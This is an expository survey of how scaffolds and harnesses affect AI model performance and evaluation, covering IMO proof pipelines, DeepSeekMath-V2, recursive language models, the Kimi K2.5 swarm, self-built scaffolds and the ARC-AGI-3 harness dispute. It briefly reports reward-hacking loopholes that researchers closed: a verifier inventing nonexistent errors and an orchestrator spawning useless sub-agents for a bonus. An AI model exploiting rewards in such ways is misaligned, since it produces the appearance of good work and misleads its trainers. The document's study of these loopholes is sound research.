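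Some parts of a scaffold can't be trained into the model. A model can learn to call an interpreter or a proof checker, but the tool still has to be available when the model needs it. If the scaffold relied on a verifier that will be missing later, such as an answer key, the trained model must rely on its own judgement instead. Code is also more reliable than trained behaviour, because a trained model may run more or fewer checks than the fixed number a loop enforces, such as five.

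Another advantage of separate calls is that repeated checks are less likely to share the same error. Suppose a checker misses the flaw in a bad proof 30% of the time. If five checks err independently, the bad proof passes all of them with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. If a model makes all five checks in one line of thought, and missing the flaw once makes it miss the flaw again, the figure stays near 30%. Five separate calls to the same model fall somewhere in between, because they use the same weights and so tend to miss the same flaws.

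### Verify and refine at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship of school mathematics, sets six problems that each require a full proof. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) attempted the problems using only prompts, without training, web search or code execution by the model. Their scaffold prompts a model to write a proof, then review and improve it. The same model is then prompted to act as a strict grader, listing errors and gaps without fixing them. An optional step removes mistaken complaints, after which the model revises the proof and grades it again. The scaffold accepts a proof only if it passes the grader five times.

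With each of three public models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5), the scaffold solved five of the six problems of IMO 2025. MathArena, an independent evaluator, had given the same models 32 attempts per problem, let each model pick its most promising one, and had people grade it. The models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. (Huang and Yang put their own result at about 85.7%. Five problems out of six is 83.3%, so the higher figure presumably counts points: 36 of the possible 42.)

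Both sides use the same three models, so a difference in models can't explain the gap. But their compute budgets differ, so the comparison doesn't quite isolate the pipeline's contribution, although Huang and Yang say it does. The baseline had exactly 32 attempts to choose from, whereas Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure repeatedly to get a correct solution, and a single accepted proof takes at least seven calls. Some of the benefit may also have little to do with criticism. Gemini 2.5 Pro can think for at most 32,768 tokens per call and almost always used them all on the first draft, so the second call partly just gave it more room to think.

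In a later test, the same evaluator, MathArena, assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without the scaffold on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. The model scored 94.5% with the scaffold and 57.7% without it, which ranked third and 92nd among 434 human participants. The scaffold still used more computation, but nobody could have tuned it to those problems, because the competition took place after Huang and Yang had published their code.

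In 2023, loops of this kind mostly made answers worse, because the models couldn't distinguish their good answers from their bad ones. The newer models must be better at this, at least when grading proofs with a separate prompt, though Huang and Yang didn't measure how much better. Their impression is that the grader seldom misses a critical error but sometimes flags gaps that mathematicians would accept.

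In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade its own proofs. They had found that a model trained to write proofs could use criticism from a separate verifier, but when it had to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier, using proofs that an earlier DeepSeek model had been prompted to write and then revise over several rounds. Mathematicians graded a sample of these proofs as complete (1), sound with minor gaps (0.5) or fatally flawed (0), and the verifier was rewarded for matching their grades. It could still earn that reward by giving a bad proof the right grade while listing errors that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed errors were real, and added its judgment to the reward.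 The quality score of the verifier's reports then rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the meta-verifier itself produced those scores.

The proof writer had to append an assessment of its proof. Let $s$ be the verifier's grade for the proof, $s'$ the writer's own grade, and $q$ the meta-verifier's mark for the written assessment. An answer in the right format earned

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,q.$$

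With $q=1$, a complete proof that the writer recognises as complete receives the full reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0 if the writer claims it is complete and 0.24 if the writer admits it failed. Admitting an error therefore raises the reward, and repairing it before finishing raises the reward much more.

This system uses an outside critic only during training. Afterwards, a single model both writes and checks. The standard is also one step removed from the mathematicians', because $s$ is the verifier's assessment of the proof. In the last two rounds of training, labels generated by the system replaced human grading entirely. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with expert judgements.

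Code outside the model still runs the loop. On hard problems, the proof-writing model detects that its proof is faulty but reaches its 128,000-token limit before it can repair the proof, so a scaffold has to send it back for another round. For the olympiad, Shao and colleagues used a much larger search. It starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, for 4,096 checks before any revision. Each round then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight critical reports and produces 512 revised proofs. The search runs for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 of its checks.

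| Model | Procedure around it | IMO 2025 | Source of the grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, GPT-5 | 32 attempts, model picks one | 31.6%, 21.4%, 38.1% | MathArena |
| The same three | Prompted verify-and-refine, repeated runs | 5 of 6 problems each | Huang and Yang |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Search with 64 checks per proof | 5 of 6 problems | DeepSeek's experts |

The equal results don't show that prompting and training are equally effective, because there were only six problems, the underlying models differ, and DeepSeek's search may have used far more computation. Measuring what the training contributed would require running the same search with the model's weights from before that training.

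Results from single attempts come closer to isolating the effect of training. In single attempts at 91 problems of Chinese league standard, DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five areas of mathematics. However, DeepSeek graded the attempts with its own final verifier, and the model had been trained largely to score well with similar verifiers. Experts graded a different benchmark of 60 proof problems, on which the model used search. It did better on the easier half than DeepThink, the system behind Google DeepMind's olympiad gold, and was competitive on the harder half.

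### Delegating to copies of the model

Delegation also moved from prompting towards training. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) addresses the problem that models handle very long inputs badly or can't take them in at all. Its scaffold stores the input as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the model's context. The scaffold tells the model how long the input is and lets the model write programs that split the text and call a language model on the pieces.

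```
session = Python with the input stored as a variable
history = length and opening of the input
repeat:
    code = model(history)
    output = session.run(code)     # may call a model on any piece
    history = history + code + length and opening of output
    if the code has set Final: return Final
```

An ordinary agent can also delegate, but it has to write out each request, whereas here a three-line loop can send a thousand. The table gives GPT-5's scores on three tasks. CodeQA has questions about large code collections. OOLONG's questions depend on nearly every line of the input, and the 20 questions in OOLONG-Pairs depend on nearly every pair of entries.

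| GPT-5 with | CodeQA | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 24.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction (summarising as the context fills) | 58.0 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, input in a file | 64.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive scaffold, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive scaffold, calls to GPT-5-mini | 62.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

On CodeQA, the coding agent with the input in a file did as well as the recursive scaffold, so the gain there comes mostly from keeping the text out of the context. The calls to other models matter when every line needs a judgement that ordinary code can't make, such as what kind of question it contains. The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction because GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, wrote the summaries.

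The prompt worked better with some models than with others. Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls on simple tasks unless the prompt included an added line warning against too many. The small Qwen3-8B struggled regardless of the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B on recorded runs of a larger model, Qwen3-Coder. They ran Qwen3-Coder in the scaffold three times on each of 750 tasks and dropped the runs that scored zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072 of 2,250. Each remaining turn became a training example, with the history so far as input and the model's next output as the target. The small model would also have learned the large model's mistakes, such as misusing the marker for a final answer in 16% of turns, so a program corrected such mistakes before training. After 48 H100-hours of training, the small model's scores in the scaffold had risen by a median of 28.3%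 across four benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, and it ran more than three times as fast.

This is only the first half of the transfer described above. The scaffold and its prompt stayed in place during training and testing, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to operate a scaffold well, but not whether it would delegate without being told to. The storage couldn't have moved into the weights, because an input of ten million tokens still has to be kept somewhere outside them.

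The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train its open model of the same name as an orchestrator, a main agent that decides for itself when to create sub-agents and what work to give them. The training tasks were too broad or too long for one agent working alone, but the prompts never asked for parallel work. The sub-agents were earlier versions of the model with frozen weights, and training treated their replies like any other tool output. This avoided the problem of working out whether a run had failed because the orchestrator planned badly or because a sub-agent worked badly.

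The reward for success wasn't enough to start the habit, because the orchestrator tended to do everything itself. The developers added a bonus for creating sub-agents. A model could earn that bonus by creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so they added another one for subtasks that got finished. Both bonuses shrank to zero during training, which left only the reward for the result. In place of total steps, the limit on each run counted

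$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_t \Big( S_t^{\text{main}} + \max_i S_{t,i}^{\text{sub}} \Big),$$

where $S_t^{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$ and $S_{t,i}^{\text{sub}}$ the number that sub-agent $i$ takes. If the orchestrator spends one step on launching three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage costs 31. Splitting the longest job into two of 15 steps cuts the cost to 16, although the amount of work stays about the same.

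On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. But a single agent with a simple rule for clearing its context scored 74.9%, so most of the gain was available without delegation. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many items, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%, and on such searches it was up to 4.5 times as fast. These figures compare a trained swarm with a single agent, so they measure the training and the additional agents together. The swarm also had a larger total budget. On BrowseComp, the main agent could take up to 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100, according to Morph's *Kimi K2.5*, a company blog post.

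### Procedures behind the provider's interface

Anyone can download K2.5 and run it without Moonshot's swarm. But most leading models are available only as a service, and the provider may run compaction, tools or several parallel attempts before returning text. Zhang and colleagues point out that their recursive scaffold looks exactly like a language model to its user, because it takes a string and returns a string.

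Users cannot tell what is behind such an interface by asking questions. A provider could run a model a hundred times per question and return the most common answer, or train it until a single attempt is nearly always right, and users could get the same replies either way. Response times are weak evidence, because a hundred parallel attempts can take hardly longer than one.

So an outsider who removes every scaffold they can reach has removed only the outermost layer. When Huang and Yang compare their pipeline with GPT-5 alone, "alone" means GPT-5 as OpenAI served it. A rise from one version of a service to the next may come from the weights, from the procedure around them, or from both, and the careful way to report it is as a gain of the service. (The provider can do better, by testing its own weights with the hidden procedures switched off.)

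Documentation can show that a procedure was trained only if it covers the training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found that K2.5 was the only industrial system in its collection whose makers publicly state that they trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Anthropic documents that its coding agent, Claude Code, can create sub-agents, but the survey counts this as evidence only about the harness. Anthropic may well have trained its models to delegate, but the feature alone doesn't show that it did.

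### Models that write their own scaffolds

The reverse also happens when a trained model writes the code that will run around it. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested this on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of visual games with undisclosed rules. They gave each model a coding agent and a nearly empty repository, and told it to build a system that plays such games. The model then played five development games through its own scaffold, received the records and scores, and could rewrite the code, twice in all. Every version also played 20 other games, whose results the model never saw. They ran the experiment three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, at a total cost of at least \$18,129.

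The table gives the average score out of 100 on the 20 unseen games. The two averages for GPT-6 Astra can be calculated from Lehmann and Vahdati's overall means. Lehmann and Vahdati report the other averages or the results behind them.

| Model, reasoning effort | First version | After two revisions | Range of the three final versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 82.9 | 94.4 | 92.6–97.6 |
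| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 42.0 | 41.9 | 22.0–54.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, extra high | 31.3 | 40.0 | 36.4–46.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 26.2 | 28.6 | 12.7–53.6 |
| Claude Fable 5, high | 21.1 | 23.8 | 13.8–31.6 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 11.7 | 15.4 | 2.5–26.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 4.2 | 0.7 | 0.5–1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.3–1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1–0.8 |

All 27 attempts produced a working scaffold, but the revisions often failed to help. They raised scores by an average of 8.4 points on the five games the models had studied and 2.8 points on unseen games (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). Without Astra, the average gain on unseen games would have been 1.7 points. Fifteen scaffolds improved and 12 got worse, but many of these changes may be noise, since one unchanged scaffold's scores had a standard deviation of 4 points across ten tests.

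One of the larger losses came when GPT-5.6 Sol revised a scaffold it had built. The scaffold had carried the model's reasoning over from call to call, and the revision replaced this with independent calls and a short memory. The cost per game fell from \$31 to \$7, and the score fell from 44.0 to 22.0.

The models could have kept the old version in any of the 54 revisions but never did. Keeping whichever version scored highest on the development games would have raised the average gain from 2.8 to 4.5 points. Lehmann and Vahdati devised this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test. Even so, the difference suggests that the models were worse at deciding whether to adopt a change than at producing one.

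Results on other tasks were similar. In the Terminal-Bench study, Wang and colleagues gave every method five rounds and no access to the tests. Scaffolds that the models had revised across all the tasks averaged 67.4%, slightly less than a single attempt in the original scaffold. Revising the scaffold separately for each task scored 71.8%, about the same as letting the model pick the best of five plain attempts. Lehmann and Vahdati cite one system, RRSI, whose improvements did carry over to new tasks. It ran for 20 to 40 rounds, with limits on the size of edits and strict rules for accepting them.

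People still build better scaffolds than most of these models do. Claude Opus 5 scores 100 on every public game in Tycho, a scaffold that Lehmann and others developed with human guidance, but only 40.0 in the scaffold it built itself. The comparison favours Tycho, because its developers used all the public games to choose its design. Astra may hardly need a custom scaffold, since it scored 99.9 on the official leaderboard with a simple scaffold that preserved its reasoning.

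### Whether a self-written scaffold counts as the model's ability

If a model succeeds by using a scaffold it wrote, one can credit the success to the model, because all the knowledge in the code came from the weights and from what the model observed. A person who builds a spreadsheet and solves a problem with it gets credit for the solution without having to solve the problem again unaided. Models already write plans and notes that shape their later steps, and a program in a file differs from a plan in the context mainly in being more reliable. The removal test also supports crediting the model, because a model that loses its scaffold can write another one.

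The opposing case is that the weights don't determine the result. GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort built three scaffolds under identical conditions, and their final scores were 12.7, 19.5 and 53.6. The weights were the same each time, so the differences came from the programs and partly from chance during play. People also supplied the coding agent, the documentation, the development games, and up to ten rounds of error reports before a scaffold had to run. A finished scaffold can also be given to another model, which then benefits from work it didn't do.

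Both arguments are sound, and they concern different quantities. Let $B(m)$ be the process by which model $m$ builds a scaffold under stated conditions, with each build a fresh draw from it. The average

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim B(m)}\big[\text{score}(m,h)\big]$$

measures how well the model builds and plays together, and it is fair to call that an ability of the model under those conditions. The score of one chosen scaffold measures an agent. For Sol at high effort the average is 28.6, and anyone who published only the best of the three would nearly double it.

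The average still mixes the ability to build a scaffold with the ability to play through it. Lehmann and Vahdati partly separated the two by having models play through each other's scaffolds. Terra and Luna scored no better in scaffolds Sol had built, so their weakness was at least partly in playing. Sol stayed near zero in scaffolds Sonnet had built, so Sonnet's scaffolds were poor enough to hold back a much stronger player.

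## When the test scaffold differs from the training scaffold

Reinforcement learning raises the average reward of runs in the training scaffold $h$, so the $J(\theta)$ defined earlier is more exactly $J_h(\theta)$. Testing the resulting weights $\theta_h$ in a different scaffold $h'$ measures $J_{h'}(\theta_h)$, which training did not optimize. Training also changes the model's behaviour in $h'$, since the same weights produce it, but without using any reward from runs in $h'$. This change can make the model perform worse in $h'$, but it often helps, because a model that has learned to search a kitchen through one set of commands has learned something about searching kitchens.

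A model is most likely to fail when the test scaffold changes something that stayed constant during training. Suppose every training run offers a tool called Go. A model that memorises the name gets the same reward as one that looks it up in the prompt each time, so the reward does not preserve the habit of looking it up. Similarly, if the training scaffold always keeps the model's private reasoning in its context, the model can work out a rule once and refer back to it later. It gets no extra reward for repeating the rule in its visible replies, and the rule is lost if the test scaffold keeps only those replies.

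### The same game with different tools

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of changed tools in ALFWorld, the household game from the ReAct experiments. They turned its commands into 13 tools, so that "go to drawer 1" became `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`, and built three scaffolds:

- The sparse scaffold gives one line of description per tool and the raw observation after each step.
- The middle scaffold adds a list of the tools that would work at that moment.
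- The rich scaffold also explains what each tool requires and what it is good for, and reports what the agent is carrying.

The list of working tools comes from the game's simulator, so the middle and rich scaffolds give the agent information it would normally have to discover.

Kim and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 3,553 tasks in each scaffold and tested them on 274 others. They also changed the tools at test time in two ways. The first only renamed the tools, so that Go became NavigateTo. The second renamed the tools and merged all 13 into five, so that Go became `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`. The prompt always described the tools in use.

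The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B in percent, with the same scaffold in training and testing.

| Training | Scaffold | Original tools | Renamed | Renamed and merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sparse | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| None | Middle | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| None | Rich | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| GRPO | Sparse | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| GRPO | Middle | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| GRPO | Rich | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
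| GiGPO | Sparse | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| GiGPO | Middle | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| GiGPO | Rich | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

GRPO training in the sparse scaffold raised the score from 7.4% to 55.6%, and the new names barely lowered it. With the merged tools, the trained model scored 2.7%, 10.8 points below the untrained model with the same tools and scaffold. An evaluator who saw only that 2.7% would conclude that the model can't plan household tasks, even though it completes more than half of them through the interface it trained with.

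With the merged tools, ten of the twelve combinations of model, algorithm and scaffold stayed well above their untrained scores, and only one fell below. The remaining one, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO in the sparse scaffold, was level with its untrained score. New names alone also lowered that small model's score much more, from 56.0% to 19.7%.

Kim and colleagues examined the tool calls of the 7-billion-parameter models trained with GiGPO to find out what went wrong. In the sparse scaffold, 81.2% of the calls had an invalid form. The models wrote `GoTo("countertop 1")` or `GoToLocation("shelf 1")`, names that belong to neither set of tools. The moves were sensible, but the models made up commands for them instead of using the ones in the prompt. In the rich scaffold, 4.3% of the calls had an invalid form, although about a third of the valid ones were impossible at that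 moment.

Long descriptions may teach a model to read descriptions, but that can't fully explain the results, because the middle scaffold has the same one-line descriptions as the sparse one, and with GRPO it held up better than the rich one. Kim and colleagues mention using three random seeds only for the evaluation, so each row may come from a single training run, and some of the unevenness may be due to chance.

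The main pattern reappeared in WebShop, a simulated online shop, when Kim and colleagues split a general Click tool into five specialised ones. A small model trained with GiGPO in a sparse scaffold dropped from 54.7% to 33.5% and took twice as many turns. The same model trained in a scaffold that listed the selected product options dropped only from 65.3% to 61.9%.

### Adding the better scaffold afterwards

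Companies that build on a closed model can't retrain it, so they improve the scaffold around it. Kim and colleagues tested how well this works when the model was trained in a poorer scaffold.

In the main example, switching to a richer scaffold after training didn't improve the model's score. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B gained 21.6 points when moved from the sparse scaffold to the rich one. After GRPO training in the sparse scaffold, it scored 55.6% there, 55.5% in the middle scaffold and 55.4% in the rich one. Models trained in the better scaffolds from the start reached 76.2% and 77.9%.

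Some of this may be harmless, since a trained model may already have learned what the longer descriptions explain. But there is a real loss on one type of task, in which the agent has to find an object and examine it under a lamp. The untrained model succeeded in 18.3% of cases, while the model trained in the sparse scaffold never did. It still never succeeded in the rich scaffold, even though the tool description there explicitly told it that turning on the lamp while holding the object completes the task.

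Across both model sizes, both algorithms and both better scaffolds, models that got the scaffold only after training scored 3.4 to 22.5 points lower than models trained in it. The gaps were smallest for the 7-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO, which had already learned most of the game in the sparse scaffold. Another 100 training steps in the rich scaffold raised the 3-billion-parameter GiGPO model's score there from 67.6% to 75.9%, but training in that scaffold from the start gave 82.1% with 500 steps in total instead of 600.

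These small models were trained on one game, and nobody has published the same experiment on a leading model. A model trained in thousands of environments has used far more kinds of tools, so a new name should affect its performance less.

### Training in many scaffolds

If a model depends on its scaffold because the scaffold never changed during training, the obvious remedy is to vary it. Several groups now run reinforcement learning directly through finished agent products, which makes it practical to train with more than one product. Polar, a 2026 system, is one example. In *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Bai, Song and colleagues (2026) tested how much variety helps and what kind.

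The researchers divided a scaffold into five parts: system prompt, tool interface, observation format, context management and workflow. They wrote three versions of each part, giving $3^5 = 243$ possible scaffolds, and chose 18 for training. Among those 18, each version of one part appears with each version of every other part exactly twice, so the model can't learn to associate, for example, a certain prompt with a certain tool format. Each task appeared in two similar scaffolds.

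For Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, they report these success rates on ClawGym-Bench, a set of office-style tasks on files:

| Training with GRPO | Basic scaffold | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the basic scaffold only | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| In 18 scaffolds | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

When the scaffold changed, the model trained in one scaffold lost 11.7 points and the model trained in 18 lost one point. Training in 18 scaffolds barely lowered scores in the basic scaffold. However, the unseen scaffolds were new combinations of parts that had each appeared in training. Claude Code is a stricter test because Bai and colleagues didn't build it, and the advantage there is smaller. Across two model sizes, two algorithms and three benchmarks, training in 18 scaffolds always gave the better result in Claude Code, by 0.1 to 10.5 points.

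Training in all 243 scaffolds gave worse results than training in the chosen 18 for the same number of steps, even though the 243 included the ones used for the test. Training in a single elaborate product, the open-source assistant OpenClaw, also gave worse results in Claude Code than training in the 18 simple scaffolds. The OpenClaw-trained models averaged 33.4% and 36.3% there, depending on size, while the models trained in the 18 scaffolds averaged 37.2% and 41.2%.

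Outsiders rarely know how many scaffolds a company used to train a model or what those scaffolds kept in the context. For leading models, this uncertainty has led to a public dispute over one benchmark.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its "no harness" rule

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games with undisclosed rules, in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, accepts a handful of actions and doesn't reveal even its goal. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) sets out the scoring. If a typical successful person needs $h$ actions for a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent earns

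$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

for completing it and nothing if it fails. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person thus gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count more, and an official run ends a level after five times the human number of actions.

Forgetting puts an agent at a disadvantage under these rules, because pressing a button again to relearn what it does counts as another action.

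There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing models through their providers' interfaces, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are easier by design, and the official leaderboard never reports scores on them.

ARC Prize also announced in the paper that official scores would be measured without a scaffold. It wanted to measure how a system handles a problem nobody had prepared it for, and a scaffold's designers can build that preparation into it. ARC Prize had hired researchers to build scaffolds using three public games, and then tested these scaffolds on the other public games. In a variant of one game, a scaffold from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold. The scaffold's designers had evidently solved one type of game for the model. ARC Prize concluded that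 such scores measure the human intelligence in the design, and it lists them on a separate community leaderboard. The best official score at release was 0.5%.

A test described as having "no harness" still needs something to show the model the grid and carry out its moves. ARC Prize supplied a short prompt and a program that kept a running text of the game. The prompt included the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The program didn't carry over the private reasoning that came before the reply.

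### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* objected to that program. GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, which OpenAI's staff found hard to reconcile with its results in mathematics and commercial video games. They reviewed its games and found two causes of confusion.

One was that all private reasoning disappeared after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans that had led to them, so it worked out the game afresh each time. The other was that once the text exceeded 175,000 characters, the program deleted the oldest part. OpenAI switched on retained reasoning, which keeps the private reasoning in the context, and compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output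 tokens. (OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.)

OpenAI says it trains its models with both settings on and uses these settings in ChatGPT and Codex. If so, the official program tested Sol in a scaffold unlike the one it had trained in, much as Kim and colleagues did with their merged tools.

The experiment doesn't show that the mismatch with training caused the low score. Both settings give the model more information, which should help an agent however it was trained. Separating the two effects would require training one model with retained reasoning and a copy without it, then testing each model both ways. If retained reasoning helped both equally, the gain would come from the information, and any extra gain in the first model would be the effect of training. Only a company like OpenAI could do this for a leading model, and OpenAI's post reports no such comparison.

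It also changed both settings at once, and a company has an interest in showing that a poor score was the tester's fault. But the gain is credible, because in the experiments with self-written scaffolds, Sol's score halved when a revision to the scaffold stopped carrying the model's reasoning from one call to the next.

### GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses

ARC Prize now runs two versions of its test harness. According to its testing policy, the Standard harness has the same minimal interface for every provider and lets the model carry forward notes of its choosing, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the context features that the model's provider designed.

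ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives September 2026 results for both on the semi-private games. The reasoning effort setting controls how much private reasoning the model produces.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | \$26,000 | \$17,000 |
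| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | \$37,000 | \$18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | \$41,000 | \$19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | \$48,000 | \$19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | \$38,000 | \$21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | \$50,000 | \$23,000 |

With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly affects the score. One game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points, so most of the differences in that column are no larger than a single game. In the Standard harness, the score depends heavily on effort, and from low effort upwards, more reasoning steadily narrows the gap. That fits OpenAI's diagnosis, because a model that has to work out the game afresh before every move will do it better with more time to think. The Provider Adapter's extra memory also reduced token use, by 49% where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort.

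The bottom row is the most informative because the Provider Adapter leads by 61.5 points even though there should be no private reasoning for it to retain. If the setting does what its name suggests, the difference must come from compaction or some other detail of the provider's format.

Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no private reasoning as it did at low reasoning effort. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. One possibility is that without private reasoning, Astra wrote its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may have done that working in private reasoning, which was then lost. Anyone with the game records could check this guess by comparing the length of the visible replies at the two settings.

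### Which part of the memory matters

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) is the best attempt to separate the causes of the gap. Lencevicius ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games and changed the Standard harness into the Provider Adapter step by step.

| Old turns | Prompt invites notes | Earlier reasoning sent back | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard harness) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
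| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter harness) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summaries alone closed 86% of the gap. Gemini came close to its best result without access to its earlier reasoning, as long as the prompt included a sentence inviting it to write down anything worth remembering. When Lencevicius removed that sentence, the score fell by 27 points, but sending back the earlier reasoning more than made up for the loss. Visible notes and retained reasoning seem to serve much the same purpose here, so a model can do without one if it uses the other well.

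Lencevicius stresses that the numbers are shaky. He counted one run per cell, and two runs of the same game in the same harness differed by 40 points. Had he followed the rules he fixed in advance, he would have counted a different run of one game, and the step that restores the reasoning would account for 35% of the gap instead of 57%. He also chose games on which the Provider Adapter was known to help.

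A more controlled experiment in the same paper shows why losing old turns hurts performance so much. Lencevicius built short artificial tasks in which the agent sees a fact early and needs it much later, after the scaffold has dropped that part of the text. When the agent could look the fact up again, gpt-6-luna, a cheap OpenAI model, succeeded in all 200 tasks. When it couldn't, it succeeded in only 15, about what guessing would give, even though its ability was the same. A small Claude model succeeded 200 times when it could look the fact up and never when it couldn't.

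ARC-AGI-3 lies somewhere between these cases. A player can rediscover a forgotten rule, but has to spend actions on it.

These results suggest that missing information is the main cause, at least for Gemini. They don't rule out an effect of training, because Google may have trained Gemini on summaries too.

### The case for each harness

ARC Prize argues for the Standard harness on two grounds. It treats all models alike, so a difference in score can't come from one company's better memory software. It also withholds nothing the model needs, because the model sees every frame and can write down anything. ARC Prize believes a general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. A person who knows they will forget everything except their notes takes careful notes, and a capable model should be able to do the same.

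In the Standard harness, Astra developed a shorthand for its notes, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for moving coloured parts of a mechanism. ARC Prize found these notes more precise and denser than other models' notes. Astra scored 62.7% with these notes, and no other model had come near that score in this harness.

The objection is that using the same harness for every model doesn't make the test equally hard for them. The Standard harness is one $h'$, and it may be close to the scaffold in which one company trained its model and far from another's. A model that reasons in private loses a lot in it, while one that reasons in visible text loses little. The comparison with human players supports both sides. ARC Prize points out that its testers solved the games at first contact without tools or preparation, but they could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

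The original reason for banning scaffolds doesn't apply to these settings either. Unlike the Duke scaffold, which contained strategies for certain games, retained reasoning and compaction contain nothing about any game. Any developer who uses OpenAI's interface can switch them on.

In the Provider Adapter harness, however, a comparison between two companies' models is partly a comparison of their memory software, because each provider designs its own features. ARC Prize also can't read or check the retained reasoning that it sends back.

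The right harness depends on the purpose. A developer choosing a model for a product should look at the Provider Adapter score, because the product will run the model with its provider's settings. The Standard score is better for comparing how well models manage in a bare interface that no company designed for its own model. But a low Standard score is poor evidence that a model can't learn unfamiliar rules. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% in the Standard harness but 98.0% on the same set of games, with the same weights, when it could keep what it had learned.

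ARC Prize publishes results from both harnesses on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, so readers have to check the labels before comparing two entries.

### Which scores can stand side by side

The scores in this dispute differ in model, games and memory.

| Model | Score | Games | What the scaffold kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Semi-private | Recent moves and visible replies |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | Public | Recent moves and visible replies |
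| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Public | Private reasoning, summaries |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Semi-private | Recent moves and visible replies |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.95% | 25 games, apparently the public set | Complete log, files, programs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Semi-private | Recent moves and visible replies |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Semi-private | Private reasoning, summaries |

When Astra appeared, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although both the model and the scaffold had changed between the two scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this error and admits that TNW had made it too. In the Standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points of the apparent improvement are present only when Astra gets a better memory than Sol had.

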